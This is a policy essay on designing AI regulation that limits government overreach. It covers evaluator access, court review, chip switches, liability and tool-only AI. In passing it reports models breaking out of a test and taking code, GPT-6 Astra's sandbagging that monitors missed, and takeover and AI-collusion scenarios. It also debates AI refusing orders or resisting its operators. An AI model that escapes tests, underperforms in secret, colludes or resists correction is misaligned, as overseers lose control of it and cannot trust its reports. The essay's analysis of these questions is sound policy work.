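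*Toward a Federal Framework*, a more cautious paper from the think tank CSIS, compares state bills with foreign rules up to June 2026 and suggests that they could provide a blueprint for Congress. The most ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. A similarly modest federal law would be hard for the government to abuse, but would also give it little power to stop an AI model.

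### A regulator that doesn't build or run AI

A body that approves AI models but does not build or run them has no competitors to hold back and no powerful system of its own to misuse. Carlsmith has this separation in mind when he asks for certification by a neutral third party. A single state-run project would remove the separation, since the same people would build the model, declare it safe and decide how to use it.

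Separation can fail because a regulator that doesn't build the technology knows less about it than the companies do. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. The knowledge gap is even wider in AI, because frontier models are newer and less well understood than aeroplanes.

Anthropic would ideally like a government agency to learn to run the evaluations itself. That would make the state less dependent on companies, but the agency's staff would need access to the most capable models, perhaps with the safeguards removed. Testing on the developer's premises would at least avoid giving the government a copy of the model.

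The state is also a customer for AI. Because the president commands the army and appoints the regulator's head, he can put pressure on the regulator, which is why people wondered whether the Commerce Department's order in June was connected to the Pentagon's dispute. Unless the head has some protection from dismissal, the regulator that approves AI systems is only formally separate from the part of the government that uses them. Congress could forbid the president to dismiss the head without good cause, though the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to do that since 2020.

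### Narrow triggers

Amodei's list of four risks blocks two of the three abuses that Patel expects from vague terms like "catastrophic risk". A model that tells users the president's tariffs are a mistake falls under none of the four risks, and neither does one that won't help with mass surveillance. But a model with its own sense of right and wrong might disobey an order, so it could plausibly count as a "loss of control" risk. Legislators would have to define loss of control much more tightly to block this third abuse.

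Numerical thresholds in law would help limit state power over AI. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) recounts that in June the government objected to a jailbreak of Fable 5, and Anthropic replied that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Neither side could point to an agreed threshold. Their talks then turned to a common framework for judging jailbreaks, which would have been more useful before the order. A statute could set a threshold in advance, for example by capping how often a skilled tester with a week to try can get usable help with a biological weapon from a model.

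Narrow wording also misses some incidents. Anthropic's proposal would require companies to report a critical incident within 15 days. Its definition covers theft or malicious alteration of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), catastrophic harm, and death or injury from a loss of control. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The models that broke into Hugging Face took code from another company during a test. OpenAI's lawyers might have argued that this fell outside the definition, unless breaking out of a test environment counts as deception.

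Thresholds go out of date too. DeepSeek-R1 took less than half the compute at which Anthropic's proposed duties begin, and training a model of any given ability gets cheaper every year. So the company wants an agency to review the criteria annually and perhaps replace the compute threshold with one based on capabilities. But each review gives officials a chance to widen the rules. Amodei admits that fixed lists have caused trouble even in his company's voluntary policies. He thinks requirements that hardly matter can easily take up 95% of the effort while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list.

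### Reasons, review and an end date

Anthropic's options for preventing overreach address most of the problems with the June order. The agency would have to sue for a remedy instead of imposing one. It could act only on listed violations, such as a missing risk report, an evaluator who had too little access, or an assessment that found a significant risk of catastrophe. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could challenge the agency in a fast-track court. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could act first, but its order would be reversed after a set period unless a court upheld it.

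An agency that publishes its reasons for acting against a company will find it harder to pass off a grudge as a safety measure, because other companies and the press can check whether rival models have the same fault. The agency could keep the instructions for a jailbreak secret and still disclose the kind of danger, the test that revealed it and what the company must fix.

An expiry date protects people only if renewal is a real decision. Suppose that a court reviews an unjustified order every two weeks and wrongly renews it with probability r. The order then lasts on average:

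14 ÷ (1 − r) days

If a court wrongly renews an unjustified power half the time, that power lasts four weeks on average. If it wrongly renews 99 times in 100, the average is 1,400 days, or nearly four years. The secret court that authorized the bulk collection of American phone records heard only the government's side. Its orders expired about every 90 days, and it kept renewing them. For expiry to limit state power, someone must therefore argue against renewal in court, with access to the evidence and lawyers cleared to read it.

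### More than one key

A law can also require several independent bodies to approve an order, such as a technical agency, a court and a panel chosen by the legislature. Requiring unanimity is not always best. In this illustration, each of three bodies recognises a real danger 90% of the time and would approve an abusive order 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

| Who must agree to a halt | A real danger leads to a halt | An abusive order gets through |
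|---|---|---|
| A single body | 90% | 20% |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 49% |
| Any two of three | 97% | 10% |
| All three | 73% | 0.8% |

Requiring two out of three bodies to agree does better than relying on a single body on both counts. Anthropic's court option is closer to the last row, because a halt based on risk requires an assessment to find the danger, the agency to sue and a judge to agree. That would protect very well against abuse, but on these figures it would miss more than a quarter of real dangers. A law could combine the rows by letting one body order a halt for a few days and requiring a second to extend it.

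The table holds only if the three bodies make their decisions independently. If one president appoints all three, or all three rely on the same evaluator's report, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and three keys will offer little more protection than one.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators independent of both the government and the company make it harder for officials to invent a danger or for executives to hide one. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to stronger outside assessment, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month Donald Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

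Of the two, Anthropic went further. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. The company can't veto their findings. It can demand narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, has the lowest of three tiers of access and needs approval to publish.

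Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, since some details would help attackers or competitors. That is a fair reason for redactions, though readers may need those same details to judge a risk.

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out narrower assignments at the company for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has six people for four months, who will examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

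Under Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. The terms are stricter about what employees tell the assessors, which Apollo can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

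If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the station that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

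These terms would be a poor basis for a public regulator. Employees are unlikely to report something damaging through a channel that alerts their employer. Evaluators also need enough time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers had six days on site at OpenAI and left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident. Both companies also choose their own evaluators. Anthropic has suggested legal remedies, including public funding, government ratings of evaluators, and random assignment of the best ones in high-stakes cases, but neither company has bound itself to accept an evaluator it didn't choose.

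### Limits on the government's own use of AI

A government can follow every rule about other people's models and still use its own to spy on its citizens. The Fourth Amendment protects Americans against unreasonable searches, but it mostly doesn't cover data they have handed to a bank, phone company or email provider, and agencies can buy such data in bulk. (Patel writes that the amendment gives this data no protection, which is slightly overstated, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of a phone's location from the phone company.) Amodei would close this loophole, because AI can infer intimate details from records that used to be too numerous for anyone to read.

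He would also ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, including in police work, but allow them against foreign enemies. Abroad, the weapons and the systems that coordinate them would be subject to courts, legislation and senior human officers. A court or legal review panel might even hold an "off switch", which could stop a president from using a drone army to stay in office. But an enemy could target a remote switch. Commanders would also have good military reasons to ask for exceptions for weapons that keep fighting when they lose contact, and each exception would leave fewer weapons that the court or panel could switch off.

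Amodei's most unusual proposal would give anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution or a regulatory case, a right to AI advice at least as capable as whatever the government uses in that case. This would preserve some balance when a small firm with one human lawyer faces an official with a thousand AI lawyers. But a court could enforce the right only if it knew what the government was using, and agencies would be tempted to classify their best systems.

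Patel points out a weakness in all these limits. No government calls its own programme mass surveillance, and officials can secretly interpret a statute to mean something its authors never intended. Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, thinks better laws won't be enough against an executive branch powered by superintelligence unless legislatures and courts use AI to expand their own oversight, while keeping people in charge. An inspector with such tools could examine every database query an agency made, instead of a sample. Fisher's remedy works only if the overseers' AI is about as good as the executive's and comes from a supplier the executive doesn't control.

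### Should AI systems refuse orders?

Patel wants AI soldiers and officials to have convictions that could lead them to disobey, as the East German border guards did and Stanislav Petrov did when he kept quiet about a false missile alarm. A common compromise is to make AI systems refuse only plainly unlawful orders, so that they enforce the law rather than their own opinions.

That rule wouldn't have covered either of Patel's cases. East German law allowed guards to shoot at people who tried to flee, so a machine that refused only unlawful orders might have fired. German courts convicted some of the guards who had done so, but only after the state had ceased to exist. Petrov received no unlawful order and broke protocol because he doubted his instruments. The same machine might have followed protocol and reported the missiles his instruments showed.

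A broader rule brings back the objection that refusal is itself a kind of misalignment. People who can't correct a system because it disagrees with them have lost some control over it, however admirable its reasons. The problem is smaller if a system refuses openly, unlike GPT-6 Astra. It could give its reasons and report the order to a court or inspector, but would never sabotage the work, deceive its operators or resist shutdown. Refusal was enough for the border guards, who only had to hold their fire. Amodei similarly suggests that developers could train weapons to seek out and respond to legitimate oversight.

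Someone still has to decide what the system will refuse. Patel likes Amodei's idea that companies should train models on different constitutions (written statements of the values a model should follow) and let users choose among them. He thinks it would be very dangerous for the government to dictate those values. But a government that can choose its supplier can pick the most obedient model available.

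A state may also be able to adjust the model it has. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, had Claude write thousands of stories and pieces of advice based on its constitution, and used them to train small add-ons for other models. The operator can set the strength of an add-on while the model is running. When an attacker pressed the model over several turns, the better version of the add-on made it resist about 30 percentage points more often. At that setting, refusals of harmless requests also rose by 10 to 18 points. Add-ons trained on a handbook with no moral content made models easier to talk into harmful answers.

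The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers were trying to strengthen safeguards. But an operator can use the same method to weaken them. Refusal protects citizens from a rogue official who has to use a model as it comes, but much less from a ministry with its own copy and engineers to retrain it.

### One alarm under two systems

Suppose an employee gives a regulator test logs suggesting that a widely used model will guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The logs look genuine, but nobody at the agency has repeated the test.

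In a discretionary system, the law lets officials issue any order necessary to prevent "threats to national security." For example, an agency's head could send a company a secret letter ordering it to switch off a model, and the company would do so that evening. If the company objected, it would have to persuade the officials who issued the order, and they would decide when to lift it.

The constrained system combines the designs above. The agency confirms that biological weapons are on the statutory list and issues a 14-day order the same evening. It publishes its reasons but seals the logs. An outside evaluator who already works inside the company repeats the test by day 4. On day 10, a judge with technical advisers hears the agency, the evaluator and the company. If a second body doesn't confirm the danger by day 14, the order lapses, and the agency can't issue another on the same evidence.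 If the court upholds the order, the model returns once it passes a published test.

| | Discretionary system | Constrained system |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Off within hours | Off within hours, but only if the law allows provisional orders |
| Evidence is sound | The model stays off as long as officials wish | The model stays off unless the court makes a mistake |
| Evidence is wrong | The halt lasts until officials change their minds | The halt ends by day 14 unless the court makes the same mistake |
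| Room for abuse | Officials can act without evidence, against one company, in secret | Officials can do up to two weeks of harm, then have to defend it in public |

Constraints need not slow the first response, but some designs would. Under Anthropic's strictest option, an agency may not act on its own assessment of risk. An employee's logs wouldn't be enough, and the regulator would have to wait for an evaluator to confirm the danger. In this example, the model would run for about four more days. A short provisional order based on the agency's own evidence would avoid that delay, but a dishonest official could abuse it for two weeks.

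The June order lasted 18 days, so a 14-day limit would have saved Anthropic only four of them. The limit is mainly useful when officials don't relent, and because it makes them prepare for a hearing before they send the letter.

The constrained system will also return dangerous models to service more often. If 30 alarms in 100 are real and the court wrongly lifts a tenth of the justified orders, three dangerous models will go back into service. That may be acceptable for flaws that cause limited harm, but not for a model that could escape human control, where one error may be catastrophic. For that category, a legislature could reverse the burden of proof after the first 14 days, so that the company has to show that the model is safe. Officials would then have an incentive to put every case in that category, which is another reason to define loss of control tightly. Neither system can recall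 a model that people have already downloaded.

### What if the government ignores the law?

Legal limits restrain officials who mostly obey the law. A government willing to ignore courts could order a company to hand over its models regardless of the statute, so critics can fairly call a regime that relies only on legal safeguards naive.

Few governments break every law at once, though. Officials usually need lawyers to approve an order, staff to carry it out and companies to comply, and a clear rule gives each of them a reason to refuse. The safeguards in the narrower supply chain statute didn't stop the Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic, but they helped the company win before Judge Lin. Fisher warns that the protection that comes from refusal will disappear when automated institutions no longer have employees who can refuse an order or alert the public. A legislature could slow that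 loss by requiring human officers to sign and carry out every halt.

If a government also defies the courts, its power over AI depends on what the regime has physically put in its hands. Fisher advises people to assume that they will one day elect a would-be tyrant and to design their institutions so that democracy survives it. By that standard, a licensing agency that tests models on company premises is fairly safe, because the would-be tyrant would inherit only files and inspectors. A chip register would be more useful to him because it shows where the computing power is. If the chips also need a government licence to keep running, he could switch off his opponents' computers, unless other bodies hold some of the keys. A single state-run project would give him the most capable AI in the country on his first day in office, and he could then cancel the rules on its use.

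## What could work with less central authority?

A would-be tyrant inherits whatever powers earlier governments have built, which is a good reason to build as few as possible. Several writers have proposed ways to make AI safer that would leave governments with little more power than they have now. Each proposal should be judged on how much it would lower the risk from unaligned AI and how much power it would put into a few hands. Most would concentrate little power but would also do little to lower the risk, and several would still need a state to work.

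### Defence that anyone can use

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to make the world harder to attack. In *d/acc* (2025), he calls his approach "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and that people can use without relying on a central authority. His examples include air filters, quick tests for new viruses, secure software, and vaccines that local laboratories can make from public instructions. He thinks free societies do best where defence is easy, because when attack is easy, somebody can pose as the protector and stay in charge permanently.

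He applied the idea to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worst ending, an AI secretly spreads a dozen biological weapons and kills almost everyone. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the scenario gives the attacker astonishing technology while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He suggests that better indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant testing by 3, and simple boosts to the immune system by 1.5:

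4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

One person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, so an eighteenfold cut in transmission would just about stop it. Buterin's range is a 10- to 20-fold cut, and measles would still spread at the low end. But he doesn't think defences have to be perfect. An AI that already held a strong position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

In computer security, he expects defenders to win eventually, because developers with a good bug-finding AI can fix their software before they release it. In the short term, though, an attacker who had the only such AI would find plenty of holes. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), also worries about timing, and says in *An Alien Mind* that there is only a narrow window to secure critical systems with the best available models. He considers defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter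 models quickly. That argument is awkward for d/acc, since any company could describe its part in the race as defence, and Pachocki himself warns against using it as an excuse for recklessness.

A more basic problem is who would design the defences. In the discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), Abram Demski points out that the best AI systems in the scenario would do this work, and that they are all unaligned and allied with one another. They could simply do it badly. Tom Davidson suggests asking the AI for the 50 best defensive projects, asking human experts for their own list, and treating any good idea the AI missed as a warning. Kokotajlo doubts that a company's staff would ever agree on what such an omission meant.

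GPT-6 Astra's hidden underperformance supports both of them. OpenAI's monitors missed it, but one researcher worked around the underperformance by switching to a different model, which is close to the comparison Davidson had in mind.

Buterin admits that all this may take too long. If AI became dangerous within about five years, he would want a way to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permission every week. Each permission would cover every chip or none, so officials could not single out one company or exempt an army. Epoch AI's best guess is that better algorithms would make up for a 90% cut after one year and a 99% cut after two, so the halt would not stay useful for much longer than he intends.

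However, any one of the three bodies could stop the world's largest AI systems by refusing to sign. Abuse is less tempting because a body that refused for bad reasons would also shut down its own side's chips. Still, the best-known decentralised plan relies on this worldwide off switch as a backup.

### Looking into the urn

Defenders also need to know which inventions to prepare for. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis compares invention to drawing balls blindly from an urn. *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply by the astronomer Milan Ćirković in the journal *Global Policy*, proposes looking into the urn first. New technologies grow out of older ones, so researchers could chart them as a tree, like those in strategy games, and mark the dangerous branches before anybody reaches them. Ćirković compares this to the work of a mechanic, who can fix a car with a good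 rough picture of how it works, without knowing every part.

Such a map might give early warning of an easily made weapon, although it would also show attackers where to look. It would add less for AI, because people already know which branch is suspect and disagree about whether it is dangerous. Ćirković also doesn't address how to stop people from following a marked branch, which is the step that requires authority.

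His other proposal is to reduce the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. He suspects totalitarian rule creates many of them, and he names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade Earth. Surveillance meant to catch people like her could therefore create more of them, and governments would see them as a reason for more surveillance.

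This loop is plausible, but a novel is a weak basis for policy, and Ćirković calls for more research. If he is right, worldwide surveillance would prevent less harm than Bostrom's argument suggests. But reducing fanaticism would do little about unaligned AI, because a company can build it without wishing anyone harm. Ćirković offers his proposals as additions to Bostrom's and accepts that in an unlucky world something like the panopticon might still be necessary.

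### Many developers, few rules

Dwarkesh Patel would ban destructive uses of AI instead of creating an approval agency, and would rely on competition to stop any one company from dominating. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, he concedes that safety measures slow a company down and achieve little unless its rivals adopt them too. He says he doesn't know how to design a regulator that could fix this problem without tempting officials to take control of AI.

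Such bans also do little about a model that commits a crime no user asked for, as OpenAI's models did in July. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) recounts a more extreme scenario from Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, in which AI agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Such an agent would have no user for the law to punish.

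Competition could still help if well-behaved AI systems could contain a dangerous one. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of building a dangerous system.

| | One developer | Five developers, independent failures | Five developers, identical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one system is dangerous | 10% | 41% | 10% |
| Every system is dangerous | 10% | 0.001% | 10% |

Having five independent developers instead of one makes a catastrophe about four times as likely if a single dangerous system is enough to cause it, but extremely unlikely if one good system can stop all the bad ones. However, Demski expects their systems to fail in much the same way, because even hundreds of companies would use similar methods and data. Lukas Finnveden adds that several unaligned systems might cooperate against people and divide the gains.

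A good system also has to arrive in time. Kokotajlo would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expects making an AI safe to set a careful company back by more than three months. Davidson thinks a six-month delay would be fine, because an AI takeover and the physical defences against it would both take years. His reply is convincing if the attacker needs factories and robots, but much less so if it only needs to break into computers.

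### Companies that hold back

A company can also slow down without waiting for its rivals or the government. Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead", where the company uses its advantage to work on safety and resumes before others catch up, from dropping out of the race and accepting that it will fall behind. Neither gives anyone new power over other people, although racing to get a lead might.

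Anthropic tried a version of this on November 30, when Dario Amodei announced that the company would not begin pre-training its next model until at least January. (Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities.) He said no safety incident had prompted the decision. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the delay is at least six weeks, dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees are joining them. Smaller research projects are continuing and will make up for some of the lost time.

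Six weeks is a real sacrifice in this industry. If Anthropic made no progress in that time, a rival with about three quarters of its compute could catch up, based on Epoch AI's best guess for the pace of algorithmic progress. But Business Standard reports that Amodei has said reducing the risk substantially would take an extra year or two, which is roughly nine to 17 times as long.

He also promised a trial rule for AI that improves AI. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he sees this as a small first step towards a speed limit. Two weeks might be enough to notice a fault like Astra's, but probably not to find its cause.

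Dropping out of the race would be a much bigger step. Carlsmith thinks a company might do it because it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity, even if somebody else will, and could still publish safety research afterward. No leading developer has dropped out. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He also says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, though he believes it is trying its best. Since Anthropic has stayed in the race even with someone who holds these views in a senior position, we shouldn't count on companies to drop out.

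Elon Musk has suggested that rival AI companies test one another's models before release. They have the skill to find faults that a government inspector would miss and a motive to look hard, but they also have a motive to exaggerate what they find. People who fear a cartel also worry about giving a small group of companies the power to delay newcomers.

The historical record is discouraging too. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the scientists who agreed on limits for DNA research in 1975 with Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 MAX while trying to catch up with Airbus. Even the people who are now slowing down don't think their example will be enough. Amodei wants a law because he thinks nothing else can make every company comply, and Pachocki hopes for voluntary slowdowns only until common safety standards exist.

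### Making someone pay

Liability works through existing courts and doesn't require officials to predict which models will be dangerous, which is why Buterin likes it. He criticises SB-1047, a failed Californian bill, for applying only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to adapt from an existing model. Soon afterwards, DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million.

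He would put much of the liability on users, because they decide what an AI does and, if liable, would demand systems that follow their instructions closely. Since many users could never pay for a disaster, he accepts that the companies that build and host models should be liable as well. He also suggests charging the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks to do catastrophic harm. This would give everyone a reason to secure their computers, but it can look unfair. Under this rule, Hugging Face would have owed damages for being hacked if the July attack had led to a catastrophe.

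The deterrent effect of liability stops growing once a company has nothing left to lose. If courts awarded $10 million for every death, Anthropic, which was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, would be bankrupt after 175,000 deaths. Its owners would lose no more money if another billion people died, and after extinction nobody would be left to file a lawsuit.

Courts could instead make companies pay for near misses. If a near miss had a 1% chance of causing extinction, the charge would have to be 1% of the damages for eight billion deaths. That is $800 trillion, which no company could pay either.

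Insurance would help with smaller disasters. An insurer that might have to pay for an accident would inspect the company and charge more for careless work, without any power to ban a model. But insurers have limited money. In 1957 they would not cover the worst accidents at American nuclear power plants, so Congress capped the industry's liability and made the government responsible for part of the cost. An insurance requirement for AI could end the same way, with the public carrying the largest risks.

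### Building tools instead of agents

According to Carlsmith's summary, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed in 2025 that developers should give up AI that is general, autonomous and highly capable all at once, and concentrate on tools. For example, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins is highly capable but narrow, and a chatbot that answers a question and then waits is general but not autonomous.

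A faulty tool can still do damage, but it doesn't pursue a plan of its own for weeks, so limiting AI to tools would remove most of the danger of losing control if everyone complied. Buterin similarly wants AI to be like a powered suit for the human mind. Aguirre hopes that tools can provide much of what people want from advanced AI, but Carlsmith suspects that people would have to give up more than Aguirre expects.

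Companies would also have to withdraw or restrict products they already sell. Pachocki notes that current models operate computers and carry out research projects. Even if companies agreed, a programmer can turn a chatbot into an agent by feeding its answers back to it as new instructions, so someone would have to police how people use general models. Aguirre discusses building controls into chips to do this, so his plan needs at least the licensing and chip monitoring of levels 2 and 3.

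It also would not do much to prevent tyranny, because a government could use a tool to analyse the footage from every camera in the country.

### AI that nobody commands

The philosopher Simon Friederich, like Patel, thinks obedient AI is itself a danger because of the power it gives its operator. He argues that the risk of losing control of AI is high at first and falls once developers learn to prevent it, while the risk that somebody will abuse obedient AI remains for as long as the AI exists. If the chance of a permanent seizure of power were 1% a year, it would be 63% over a century. He thinks laws about who may use the AI wouldn't solve the problem of abuse, because the AI would not resist a leader who broke them.

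Friederich suggests that liberal democracies develop AI that no individual commands and live with it in what he calls symbiosis. It would help people and respect their rights, but resist anyone who tried to take it over. His models are constitutional courts and institutions such as universities, which follow their own norms. The AI could be publicly or privately owned, as power stations are. He calls such a system "unaligned" because it doesn't simply obey its operator. But its makers would have intended this independence, so it would not be unaligned in the sense of pursuing aims they would reject.

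The AI would have to distinguish a tyrant from an elected government with unusual plans. If it got this wrong and nobody could overrule it, people would have lost control in the strict sense. Courts make mistakes too, but citizens can amend a constitution and new judges eventually replace old ones. Friederich expects the AI to develop some preferences of its own, perhaps about art or about whether people live in big cities. He also accepts that obedience is a clearer goal for developers, though in 2026 they were still failing to achieve even that.

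His plan works best if democracies build such AI first. He concedes that rushing would be very dangerous if loss of control is the larger risk, and he now thinks development may have to slow radically. So even a plan for AI without a master might first need someone to restrain the other developers.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

States might restrain one another without a treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that countries could deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Carlsmith sees a serious advantage in this, because the threat arises from existing rivalries and needs no central authority. But he thinks the arrangement looks "dangerously unstable", since it works only while countries cannot protect their projects from sabotage.

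Deterrence through the threat of sabotage conflicts with d/acc, because every improvement in the security of software and chips would weaken the threat. The world therefore can't fully rely on both. Rivals would also need to agree on what provokes an attack. Friederich points out that everybody can recognise the use of a nuclear weapon, whereas hostile uses of AI may be covert and easy to deny. From outside, a training run that is about to produce a dangerous system may look just like an ordinary one, so a country could easily sabotage the wrong data centre.

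A threatened government might also hide its data centres instead of slowing down. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". Leaders who believe this will probably move their best projects into guarded military sites, where fewer outsiders could notice a fault. Deterrence might then prevent one country from dominating the others while each kept building AI it could not control.

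### How the options compare

The scores below are judgements. The AI risk column shows how much each proposal, if carried out roughly as its supporters describe, would lower the chance of permanently losing control of AI. The power column compares each proposal with leaving AI alone.

| Option | Reduction in AI risk | Added concentration of power | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive technology (d/acc) | Moderate if AI advances slowly, low if it advances fast | Very low | Defences take years to spread, and unaligned AI might design them |
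| Buterin's chip switch | Moderate, for a year or two | Moderate | It buys time, but any one of three bodies could halt large-scale AI |
| Mapping technologies and reducing totalitarianism | Low | Very low | The danger from AI is already on the map and doesn't depend on fanatics |
| Bans on uses, with competition | Low | Low while competition lasts | A ban deters users, but the model itself may be the danger |
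| Restraint by single companies | Low | Very low | It lasts only as long as a company's lead or its willingness to lose |
| Liability and insurance | Low for extinction, moderate for smaller disasters | Low | Nobody can pay for the worst outcome |
| Tools instead of agents | High | Moderate | It removes the most dangerous kind of system, but needs licences and chip controls |
| AI that nobody commands | Uncertain, possibly negative | Low among people, very high in the AI | It could resist a tyrant, but people might be unable to correct it |
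| Threats of sabotage | Low, possibly negative | Moderate | It restrains bids for dominance, but pushes AI into secret military projects |

Tool AI scores high in the risk column only on the assumption that people comply. Without enforcement it would score low, because a single developer who ignored the rule could build the kind of system everyone else had given up. The score for company restraint would rise to moderate if one careful developer had a lead of a year or two, but that lead would also give the company more power over everyone else.

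Some of the options work better together. Liability gives companies a reason to buy the defences Buterin wants, and a company that holds back can use the time to secure its systems, as Anthropic says it is doing. These combinations add almost nothing to the power of the state. They would also be worth having if AI turned out less dangerous than people fear, because secure software and clean air also protect against human attackers and ordinary diseases.
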